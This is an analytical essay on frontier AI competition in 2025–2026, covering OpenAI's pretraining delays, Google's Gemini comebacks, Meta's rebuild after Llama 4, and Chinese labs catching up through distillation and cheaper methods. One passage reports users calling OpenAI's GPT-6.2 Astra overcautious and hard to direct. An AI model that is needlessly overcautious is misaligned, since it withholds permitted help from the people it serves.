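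GPT-5.5 followed on 23 April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* describes it as OpenAI's response to months of losing business customers to Anthropic, built on the first base model the company had completely retrained since GPT-4.5. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "a new base, a new pre-train" that drew on about two years of research, in a remark read out on the podcast CoRecursive. Its codename was Spud, so it's unclear which release, if any, Garlic became. Developers could use GPT-5.5 in their own software from the next day, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

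OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Astra in a much larger run, its largest so far, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Epoch AI had predicted a year earlier that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

The largest run did not put OpenAI clearly ahead. Willison (2026) quotes launch-day results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Astra only matched OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol and scored below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. But on a test of coding agents, Astra matched the older Claude Fable 5 at less than half the price per task.

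### Did OpenAI fail, or choose to wait?

One explanation for the long gap is that OpenAI's pretraining methods failed. The Information's sources said that improvements stopped working as the company scaled up GPT-5, the same problem other developers have had with methods tested only on small models. In this account, OpenAI turned to reasoning because its pretraining had stalled.

Epoch AI instead thinks OpenAI used its limited compute sensibly. OpenAI had two ways to improve its models and chose the one that needed far less compute at the time. On this view, it would return to bigger pretraining runs once the other method stopped yielding gains for so little compute.

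OpenAI's shortage of chips supports Epoch AI's view. By You's estimates, the company had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have needed at least 200,000 of them for about three months. If 44% of the chips were serving customers, as one estimate suggests, about 280,000 were left for research, and the run would have used over 70% of those. The true requirement may have been well above 200,000. GPT-4 reportedly used 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days. If the newer chips were three times as fast, a run with 100 times the compute would need about 830,000 of them to finish in the same time, which is more than OpenAI had.

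The timing also fits. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training spending of $2 million in September 2024 would reach $200 million by about May 2025, when tripling it would cost as much as tripling pretraining. By Chen's account, OpenAI's new push on pretraining began in about June. The $2 million is only an illustration, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the cheap gains from post-training were running out around then.

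Chen said OpenAI had bet on reasoning more than two years before the interview, when the approach was unpopular. If he's right, OpenAI started the work well before it released GPT-4.5, although it could still have moved more compute to reasoning after pretraining went badly.

Google's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI simply chose well. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google used less than 5% as much compute for post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as for pretraining it, and they think the share was still small for Gemini 3. They also say that Anthropic and xAI made significant gains from larger pretraining runs. If pretraining had become a bad investment for everyone, Google should have fallen behind in 2025, but it gained ground.

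Both explanations are probably partly right. The high returns on post-training are enough to explain why GPT-5 was a small model, but not why OpenAI had no better base ready when Gemini 3 came out, or why it needed a project to fix bugs. The two causes are hard to separate, since faults in pretraining would have made post-training look like an even better investment.

### How much time OpenAI lost

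If failed scaling caused the delay, we can estimate its length from the time between new base models. OpenAI took 14 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and 23 months to get from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, so by this measure it lost about nine months. The loss was larger if OpenAI had planned to build its next products on GPT-4.5. It said at the time that such models would be a stronger foundation for reasoning, which suggests that it had planned to do so.

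If OpenAI chose to wait, it's more useful to ask how long its products were behind. Gemini 3 took the lead in mid-November 2025. By 6 January, about seven weeks later, Kourabi and Patel had named GPT-5.2 the best model on GDPval, a test of office work that OpenAI designed.

| Assumption | Period counted | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling failed | GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, minus the 14 months OpenAI took last time | about 9 months |
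| Scaling failed, and GPT-4.5 was meant to be the next base | GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5 | about 14 months |
| OpenAI chose to wait | Gemini 3's release to GPT-5.2's lead on GDPval | less than 2 months |

These are rough guesses. The nine-month estimate depends on a single earlier interval, and if a normal gap were 18 months, the loss would be only five months. The seven-week estimate depends on one test, and OpenAI trailed Anthropic in coding for longer than seven weeks. Waiting might even have saved OpenAI time, if post-training a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have delayed GPT-5 past August.

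The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. OpenAI's pretraining could have been most of a year late while its products were only weeks behind Google's, because post-training made up for most of the delay.

### Google's slow start

Google should have been hard to beat. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it owned DeepMind, whose AlphaGo had beaten the world's best Go players. According to *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), Google had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT but held it back for fear of hurting its main business. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has instead said that the chatbot still had too many problems and that Google would probably have launched one a few months later anyway.

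Google released its first Gemini model in December 2023, more than a year after ChatGPT came out. Users soon found that it produced historically inaccurate images, and Google admitted it had "missed the mark". Google's AI summaries in Search then recommended eating glue and rocks. A start-up that depended on investors might not have survived two years of such setbacks.

### Chips, profits and distribution

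Google's main technical advantage is the TPU, a chip it designs for AI. In 2013 the company calculated that running AI at scale would require twice as many data centres, so it began building a more efficient chip. It has trained every version of Gemini on TPUs.

Google designs its own chips, so it avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin, although it still pays a smaller one to Broadcom. Patel and colleagues estimate that the TPUv7 costs Google about 44% less to own and run than Nvidia's GB200 and has about 10% less peak speed. Google therefore gets about 1.6 times as much peak compute per dollar (0.90/0.56) as a GB200 owner. The real advantage depends on how much of its peak speed each chip reaches in practice. In later tests, SemiAnalysis found that the TPUv7 gave up to 50% more performance per dollar than two other Nvidia chips.

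Rivals also get part of this benefit. Outside customers renting TPUs could pay up to 30% less per chip than for a GB200, or about 22% less for the same peak compute. Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 partly on TPUs. Patel and colleagues also argue that OpenAI had saved around 30% on its Nvidia chips before using any TPUs, because Nvidia offered better terms to keep it as a customer.

Cheap chips weren't enough to put Google ahead. In a report on an earlier model, the TPUv5e, SemiAnalysis predicted that Google could play a "brute force game" no one else could afford, while OpenAI would have to be smarter with less compute. Google had those chips through 2023 and 2024 and still trailed. It also built slowly, sometimes taking up to three years to agree a contract with a new data-centre supplier.

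Google's chips and profits did help it keep trying. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its planned capital spending for 2025 to $85 billion, more than six times OpenAI's revenue that year. Only part of that spending was for Gemini. OpenAI, by contrast, was counting on investors for another $100 billion when Gemini 3 came out.

Google can also put a new model in front of billions of people who already use its products. It added Gemini 3 to Search on the day of release, so the better model reached users without Google having to persuade them to download a new app.

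### Google's second slump

Google lost its lead within months. Pichai said in May 2026 that the next major model would arrive in June. It was widely expected to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, which never came out. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) partly attributes this to poor morale at Google DeepMind. Several leading researchers left, and on 5 August Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, handed its day-to-day management to Koray Kavukcuoglu.

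Two days later, Kan and colleagues ranked Gemini eighth or ninth and put Google's odds of returning to the front at zero. They blamed a slow, timid culture and a cloud division that had sold too many chips to Gemini's competitors. They estimated that more than 20% of the TPUs shipped between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 would go directly to Anthropic.

Google returned to the front less than eight weeks later. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the new model 53 points on the firm's general index, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 above Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous large model. Argon also abstained more often when it lacked an answer, and its hallucination rate was 15%, compared with 51% for Astra.

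But Argon needed more than twice as many output tokens per task as Astra. It cost $1.99 per task at a temporary half price, compared with $3.26 for Astra, and would cost $3.98 at full price. Google at first gave Argon only to a small group of security partners. Mills cites a Bloomberg report that some Google staff found the model lacking in internal tests, which Google disputed.

Google released three more Gemini 4 models by 18 November. 字母榜's *50天推出4款模型，谷歌想当“造物主”了？* (2026) explains that Google developed Carbon from Argon, then adapted Hydrogen and Neon from Carbon. The three models were therefore not separate pretraining successes. Google got four products in 49 days from one good model, much as OpenAI had built its releases on GPT-4o for 18 months.

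Kan and colleagues were wrong about Gemini but had a point about Google's cloud division. Its revenue grew 82% in the second quarter of 2026, while Gemini was falling behind, and some of that growth came from selling compute to the rivals that were beating Gemini. This gives Google some protection when Gemini loses ground, because Google earns more from Anthropic when Claude is popular and can spend the money on Gemini. But the sales leave Google's own researchers with fewer chips.

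### Customers mostly stayed

OpenAI had no such insurance, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when Altman declared the code red, and OpenAI has around a billion users now. Gemini had 650 million monthly users in October 2025. ChatGPT's lead is larger than it looks, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but is usually missing from a weekly total.

OpenAI's revenue kept growing too. Its run rate rose by around 60% between August and the end of 2025, the months when Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models, and then roughly doubled by August 2026. People who used ChatGPT out of habit had little reason to leave because of a Google lead that lasted a few weeks and showed up mainly in tests.

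Business customers were less loyal. Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, before OpenAI had its new base model, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI's position with businesses weakened as Anthropic's strengthened. OpenAI might have kept more of these customers if its coding agents had been built on a stronger base model.

Google's experience makes that uncertain. That winter it had arguably the best pretrained model in the world and its own coding product, Antigravity, but the surge in coding revenue went to Anthropic. Kan and colleagues estimate that Gemini's revenue run rate was $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about a quarter of Anthropic's in May. Anthropic had put more of its effort into coding, which seems to have mattered more than having the best pretraining.

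### Where they stood in November 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. OpenAI's best public model was level with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's capability index. But some users called the new Astra overcautious and hard to direct, and compared its explanations of its own work to an alien language. OpenAI said it was working on the style. A few users said they were switching to Gemini.

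Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index that month, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol at 57. All three are cheaper than their makers' flagships, so the result doesn't put Google first overall. Neon did narrowly beat Anthropic's flagship, Fable 5.2, on a coding index, though Opus 5.5 did slightly better than Neon on two other coding tests.

Google was again one of the three leading developers, though its business selling models was much smaller than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Before Gemini 4, Second Thoughts had argued that Google's many established products hindered it more than they helped. Those products had slowed Google in 2022 and perhaps again in 2026, but their revenue also funded two comebacks. OpenAI recovered without another business to support it, because investors and ChatGPT's users stayed while it rebuilt its pretraining.

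## Meta, 2025 to 2026: a weak model, then the purchase of researchers

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and it disappointed almost everyone. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then spent billions of dollars on a new AI team, much of it recruited from rivals. Meta needed 12 months to release a competitive model and about 18 to get close to the best models.

| Date | Event | Months since Llama 4 |
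|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Meta buys 49% of Scale AI and forms Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2 |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark | 12 |
| 9 July 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark 1.1 | 15 |
| 12 October 2026 | Meta releases Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 18 |

### What Llama 4 cost Meta

Meta made Llama 4's reception worse by publishing misleading benchmark scores. Kahn's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that the company later admitted raising some of the scores by using unreleased versions tuned for particular tasks. The downloadable version did worse. Meta also held back Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model and the subject of the rumours about a faulty routing method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour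 of a closed model.

Meta gave its Llama models away, so it had few sales to lose, but it did lose standing with outside developers. According to VentureBeat, Llama had built a huge and loyal following since early 2023, and Llama 4 brought that success to a halt.

Meta's main business, advertising, continued as before and brought in more than $40 billion a quarter. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors cared about AI mainly as a way to improve Meta's apps and sell more ads.

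### A new laboratory

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, valuing it at about $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer. Only part of the sum can be counted as spending on talent, because Meta also received a large share of a business.

On 30 June, Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI work under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a memo to staff, he named 11 researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*). Most of the star recruits went to a small group called TBD Lab, which builds the largest models. The Decoder reports that this group answers directly to Zuckerberg and has full access to Meta's infrastructure.

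Meta expected to spend $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025, according to Gizmodo, with data centres and AI hiring driving the increase. Its stake in Scale cost about a fifth as much.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Meta released Muse Spark just over nine months after Zuckerberg's memo and, unlike Llama, kept it closed. The day before the release, Epoch AI mentioned reports that Meta's next model, codenamed Avocado, would be closed, so Avocado was probably Muse Spark.

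Muse Spark was competitive but not the best. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, it got 10.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 5.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and a little over 7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It beat all three on a health benchmark. These were Meta's own figures, a reason for caution after Llama 4, but Artificial Analysis's independent tests also showed a big improvement, from 18 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 52 for Muse Spark, according to *Meta Launches Muse Spark, Its First Proprietary AI Model From Superintelligence Labs*.

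Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) conceded that the model had gaps in coding and long tasks, the skills that had made Anthropic's revenue surge that winter. Muse Spark 1.1 improved on both in July, but it still trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on one coding leaderboard (Fortune, 2026). Meta promoted it mainly for its low price.

In early September, Muse Spark 1.3 outscored GPT-6 Astra in Artificial Analysis's launch-day results. Muse Wonder Full followed in October and came within two points of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which scored 58, according to *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026). Muse Wonder Full led on a test of legal work and on some long coding tasks. But when asked to rebuild whole programs from scratch, it scored 59%, compared with 70.5% for Opus 5.5.

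Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its index, with half the weight on coding and science, and the gap looked much wider. Opus 5.5 again scored 58. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full can't have scored more than 50. Meta was therefore two points behind or at least eight, depending on which tests matter more to the reader.

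### Where the improvement came from

Meta says its new pretraining methods can match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Its researchers trained a series of small models, fitted a curve to the results, and used it to estimate how much compute the new methods would need to reach a given level of performance. The trend in small models may not hold for larger ones.

If the estimate is right, much of the gain was probably Meta catching up. The models came out a year apart, and Epoch AI estimates that the industry progresses threefold each year, which leaves a further gain of more than three times to explain. Either Meta's new team was unusually good or Llama 4 was unusually inefficient, and Llama 4's reception suggests that its inefficiency explains at least part of the gain.

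Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes the next improvement partly to larger base models. Meta compared its models on tasks it had targeted in post-training and on unfamiliar ones, and Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 predicted. Meta trained Muse Wonder Full at Prometheus, a data centre with about a gigawatt of power. Because the new researchers also had far more computing power than most people in their field, their results can't show how much of the improvement was due to skill.

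### Why one researcher can cost $75 million a year

Pay in AI research varies enormously. The figures for junior researchers below come from Epoch AI, and the highest reported offer from The Decoder.

| | Approximate pay per year |
|---|---|
| Junior researcher at DeepSeek | $100,000–200,000 |
| Junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic | $350,000 |
| Meta's highest reported offer in 2025 | $75 million ($300 million over four years) |

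Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China. It thinks higher pay is one reason most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

Meta's top pay offers seem less strange when compared with its spending on compute. At $2 per chip-hour, the roughly one million H100-equivalents used by its frontier lab cost $17.5 billion a year. A researcher paid $75 million covers their cost by making a year of that compute 0.43% more productive, for example by finding a slightly better training method or stopping one bad experiment early.

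A developer with a tenth of the compute would need a 4.3% improvement from the same person to justify the same pay. The companies with the most chips can therefore justify the highest pay, which strengthens the leaders' advantage. But nobody knows in advance who will find the improvement. Meta was paying researchers for what they had done at other companies, where they had different colleagues and tools.

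### Shares, chips and colleagues

Much of a researcher's pay comes in shares. Anthropic shares worth $1 million in September 2025 would have been worth about $5 million by the following May, or somewhat less after allowing for the new shares Anthropic issued to investors. Meta was already one of the world's largest companies, so its shares were much less likely to rise fivefold in eight months, and it had to offer more at the start to compete.

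Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public. It also says some expect AI to take over more of their work and want to earn as much as possible before their skills lose value. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that new recruits are coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission.

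Researchers also want plenty of compute, influence over what the company builds, and freedom to try their own ideas. TBD Lab could offer the compute. But in the month Meta began its hiring spree, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was attracting engineers with a product programmers liked and a reputation for taking safety seriously, neither of which Meta could easily buy.

Hiring people who already work together can save a new lab time, because they know each other's strengths and each understands a different part of the system. Meta hired four OpenAI researchers on one day in June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). It also hired all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office, according to Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*.

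However, Fortune (2025) cites a 2011 study of Wall Street research teams in which adding top performers eventually made results worse. The effect was small, and stock analysts aren't AI researchers, so this is only a mild warning.

Mark Chen of OpenAI said Meta's recruiting felt as if someone were "breaking into our home". OpenAI began revising its pay and preparing special packages to keep staff, so Meta's offers raised its rivals' costs as well as its own. OpenAI could raise money to match some of the offers, but a small developer could not.

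### Buying researchers also spreads what they know

A researcher who changes jobs can't legally take the old employer's code or documents, but they remember which methods worked and which wasted a month of computing time. If a failed run cost $192 million, as in the earlier example, someone who watched it fail can warn a new employer against the same mistake, and the employer pays only a salary.

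Some people carry such knowledge between several companies. Luke Metz left OpenAI for the start-up Thinking Machines in 2024, returned in early 2026 and joined Meta that August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, released 19 months after OpenAI's o1. The researchers Meta had hired from OpenAI probably helped. But Epoch AI points out that several other developers built reasoning models within months of o1, so Meta might have been able to learn how for much less money.

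Meta also lost expertise. Bert Maher, who had spent 12 years there and helped build PyTorch, joined Anthropic within weeks of the new lab's announcement, according to National CIO Review's *Turnover Hits Meta’s New AI Division as Early Hires Exit*. Meta had just offered newcomers far more than most long-serving staff could earn, which may have made it harder to keep people like him, though the article doesn't give his reasons.

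The law limits how far companies can exploit this. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates.

### Which way people move, and who stayed

Before Meta's hiring spree, researchers were mostly moving towards Anthropic. The talent report *#2 AI Labs* found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. It also gives the share of employees who were still at each company two years after joining:

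| Developer | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

For a while, Meta's money changed where researchers moved. Keenable counted 41 publicly reported moves between seven frontier labs from January 2025 to August 2026, and 24 of them were to Meta, mostly in June and July 2025. In 2026, more people went to OpenAI and Anthropic. These numbers are rough, because the totals differ between versions of the census and journalists are more likely to report moves by famous researchers. But Fortune (2026) describes a similar pattern in separate data from the firm Zeki, with OpenAI and Anthropic gaining talent while Google DeepMind and, to some extent, Meta lost it.

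Business Insider found that at least eight people had left Meta's superintelligence team within about two months, according to Gizmodo. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* reports that Meta said at about the same time that only one active member of TBD Lab had left. Both can be true, because Meta had given the name Superintelligence Labs to its whole AI division of several thousand people, and some of those who left had been there for years and were not new recruits.

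More recruits left later. Axios wrote in August 2026 that several of Meta's prized hires had left quickly, some to OpenAI. Andrew Tulloch, one of the best-paid, was leaving by September. He had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse assistant, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026).

It is too early to calculate a two-year retention rate for the recruits of summer 2025. Spreading their pay over four years gives them a reason to stay, since people who leave early usually lose the unpaid part. But Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* points out that AI researchers, unlike athletes, rarely have long contracts, so a rival can hire them at any time. A rival can also replace the pay they would lose by leaving.

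### Who else could have paid for this

The $14.3 billion Meta spent on Scale was more than OpenAI's 2025 revenue and about three times Anthropic's, but it was only about a month of Meta's advertising revenue. The July 2026 essay *The Warring States Period* distinguishes Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX from ordinary challengers because their other businesses can pay for repeated attempts to build a frontier model. A start-up that had just released a model like Llama 4 would have needed investors willing to fund a much larger second attempt.

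Meta also had a chief executive who could ignore sceptical shareholders. MBI Deep Dives' *License to Chase the AI Frontier* argues that founders with voting control can pursue uncertain projects that hired managers would struggle to defend. Meta's recovery is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer without advertising profits, or with a more cautious board, would survive such a failure.

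One case cannot prove that buying researchers caused Meta's recovery, because Meta changed its leaders, staff, methods and data centres at almost the same time. The old team might have produced a decent model given a year and the same chips, although the account of the untested choices and weak leadership behind Behemoth makes that doubtful.

Meta has also been less successful at turning its new models into a business than at catching up in tests. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) describes the models as competitive but held back by their pricing and poor support for businesses. The smaller model, Muse Wonder, scored 44 on Artificial Analysis's new index at $6.95 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27.

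Meta does better at the cheap end of the market. Its Muse Ember model matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Meta has also offered a coding model, Muse Spark 1.2, almost free to customers who share their data. Such low prices may attract users, but they make it harder to fund new models with revenue from existing ones.

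Zuckerberg told investors in the summer of 2026 that Meta was getting many offers for its compute "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". If the Muse models don't sell, Meta could rent its chips to a competitor, as xAI did.

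## Developers with a tenth of the compute: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu

Meta recovered from Llama 4 with money that most developers don't have. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu have stayed within months of the frontier on far smaller budgets, which makes them the best evidence that a lead in revenue and compute can be temporary. All four are Chinese and release most of their models as open weights. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.ai, makes the GLM models. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

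### The size of the gap

Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The underlying figures cover a full year for Anthropic, nine months for MiniMax and six months for Zhipu. Scaling Epoch AI's numbers up to a year gives a fairer comparison:

| | Research compute | All compute | Anthropic's total as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
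| Anthropic | $4.1bn | $6.8bn | – |
| MiniMax | $0.19bn | $0.24bn | 28 |
| Zhipu | $0.37bn | $0.38bn | 18 |
| MiniMax and Zhipu combined | $0.56bn | $0.62bn | 11 |

Each of the Chinese companies had much less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute. That would still be true if they spent more later in the year, though the estimated gap would shrink a little. The gap in research compute was smaller, with Anthropic having about 11 times as much as Zhipu, because Zhipu had few customers to serve and could use a larger share of its compute for research.

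Training compute differs by similar amounts between individual models. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that shook stock markets in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. A year later, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. It scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, had scored 150.0 with about 11 times as much compute. xAI's Grok 4 had scored 147.4 with about 86 times as much, though Epoch AI thinks xAI used its compute inefficiently.

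Epoch AI considers three ways to make up for having a tenth of the compute: finding better methods, copying known ones, and distillation. These close the gap only if they help the developer with less compute more than they help the leaders. If a new method makes everyone twice as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

### Finding better methods

DeepSeek has invented several methods that save compute. Reinforcement learning compares each answer's score with an expected score, which developers usually train a second model to predict. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model answer the same question several times and uses the group's average score instead. This saves the compute and memory that the second model would have used. If two of eight answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. The right answers are then 0.75 above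 the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so training makes answers like the right ones more likely.

A developer short of chips has a strong reason to look for such savings. Its failed experiments also cost less, so it can try riskier ideas. A developer planning a huge run may prefer a recipe it knows will work.

But Epoch AI concludes that developing new methods probably favours richer developers. Testing ideas takes compute, so richer developers can test more of them, and their higher pay attracts good researchers. Some inventions, such as the transformer, save more compute in larger runs. Most major advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. DeepSeek also published its method, so its richer rivals can use it.

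Zhipu may have a counterexample, though it rests on the company's own claim about GLM-5.4, a model it released in late November 2026. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with two trillion to three trillion, about three to four times as many.

### Copying known methods

Followers can sometimes reproduce an advance within months. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, impressed biologists in a 2020 contest. Within about seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, from a general description of the design. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half as much compute.

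Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI introduced o1. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the basic method within about two weeks.

A follower that knows the method still has to do a training run. If that takes three months, the leader gains three more months of progress. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so learning from rivals doesn't replace their own research.

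In one study of such spillovers, cited by Epoch AI, a 10% rise in research spending by companies working on similar technology raised a company's own market value by 2% to 3%. Market value isn't the same as model quality, but the effect seems too small to offset a tenfold gap in compute. Rich developers can also copy poor ones, especially when the poor ones publish their models' weights. Copying therefore helps new methods spread faster but does little to make up for the difference in compute.

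### Distillation

Distillation favours followers, because the leader has no stronger outside model to learn from. Strictly defined, it trains a "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Lyon" 4%, the student learns both numbers. Customers of Claude or ChatGPT normally get only the finished text, so rivals train on that text instead.

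To test how well R1's abilities transfer to smaller models, DeepSeek used R1 to generate about 800,000 examples, or around 4 billion tokens, and trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on them. Epoch AI writes that DeepSeek trained the smaller models on R1's probabilities for every possible next token, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on the written examples. The difference matters because a rival can buy written examples.

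| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (hard contest maths) | MATH (easier contest maths) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

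The smallest model distilled from R1 scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH. On GPQA, where guessing earns 25%, its margin over guessing was only about a fifth of R1's. Distillation transfers a narrow skill to a small model much more easily than broad knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH.

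Distillation's savings across many skills matter more for competition. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one of the techniques behind that result, so sixfold is an upper limit on its contribution. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which Epoch AI treats as a distilled model, scores 4.4 points below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so GPT-5 mini is nearly four months of progress behind GPT-5, its likely teacher.

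Epoch AI guesses that the savings from distillation are several-fold but not tenfold, though it calls the evidence patchy. Distilled models can do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. A follower still has to build its own reinforcement learning, because a model learns some kinds of reasoning only through trial and error.

Distillation is cheap, though. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. If each exchange used 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes for MiniMax, the total would be 230 billion tokens, which would cost only $2.3 million even at $10 per million. By comparison, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in nine months.

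### How many months a tenth of the compute should cost

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result about sixfold a year. If these improvements reach everyone at once, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model in about 15 months (log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years).

The follower's compute usually grows too. If it triples each year while methods improve sixfold, the follower's effective compute grows 18-fold. Distillation shortens the wait further. The table assumes it saves fourfold, a value chosen to fit "several-fold":

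| Compute gap | Saving from distillation | Follower's compute | Time to match the leader's current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | none | stays the same | 15 months |
| Tenfold | none | triples each year | 10 months |
| Tenfold | fourfold | triples each year | 4 months |
| Twentyfold | fourfold | triples each year | 7 months |

With Epoch AI's slower estimate of threefold progress a year, the lags in the second and third rows would be 13 and 5 months. New methods also take time to spread, which would add to them.

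### How far behind they are

Researchers measure the lag in several ways, and their answers range from two months to more than a year:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, October 2025 | 3 months, or about 7 points |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
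| Mozilla | Length of tasks that open and closed models can do, September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed models' cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 64 days on 4 November 2026, 93 days on 3 December |

The comparison by country comes from Epoch AI, and the October 2025 and 2026 averages come from two of its analyses. The other figures come from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Raschka. The estimate of a four-month lag for a tenfold gap in compute agrees with these figures mostly by luck, because the saving from distillation is a guess, but it does show that such short lags are compatible with a large gap in compute.

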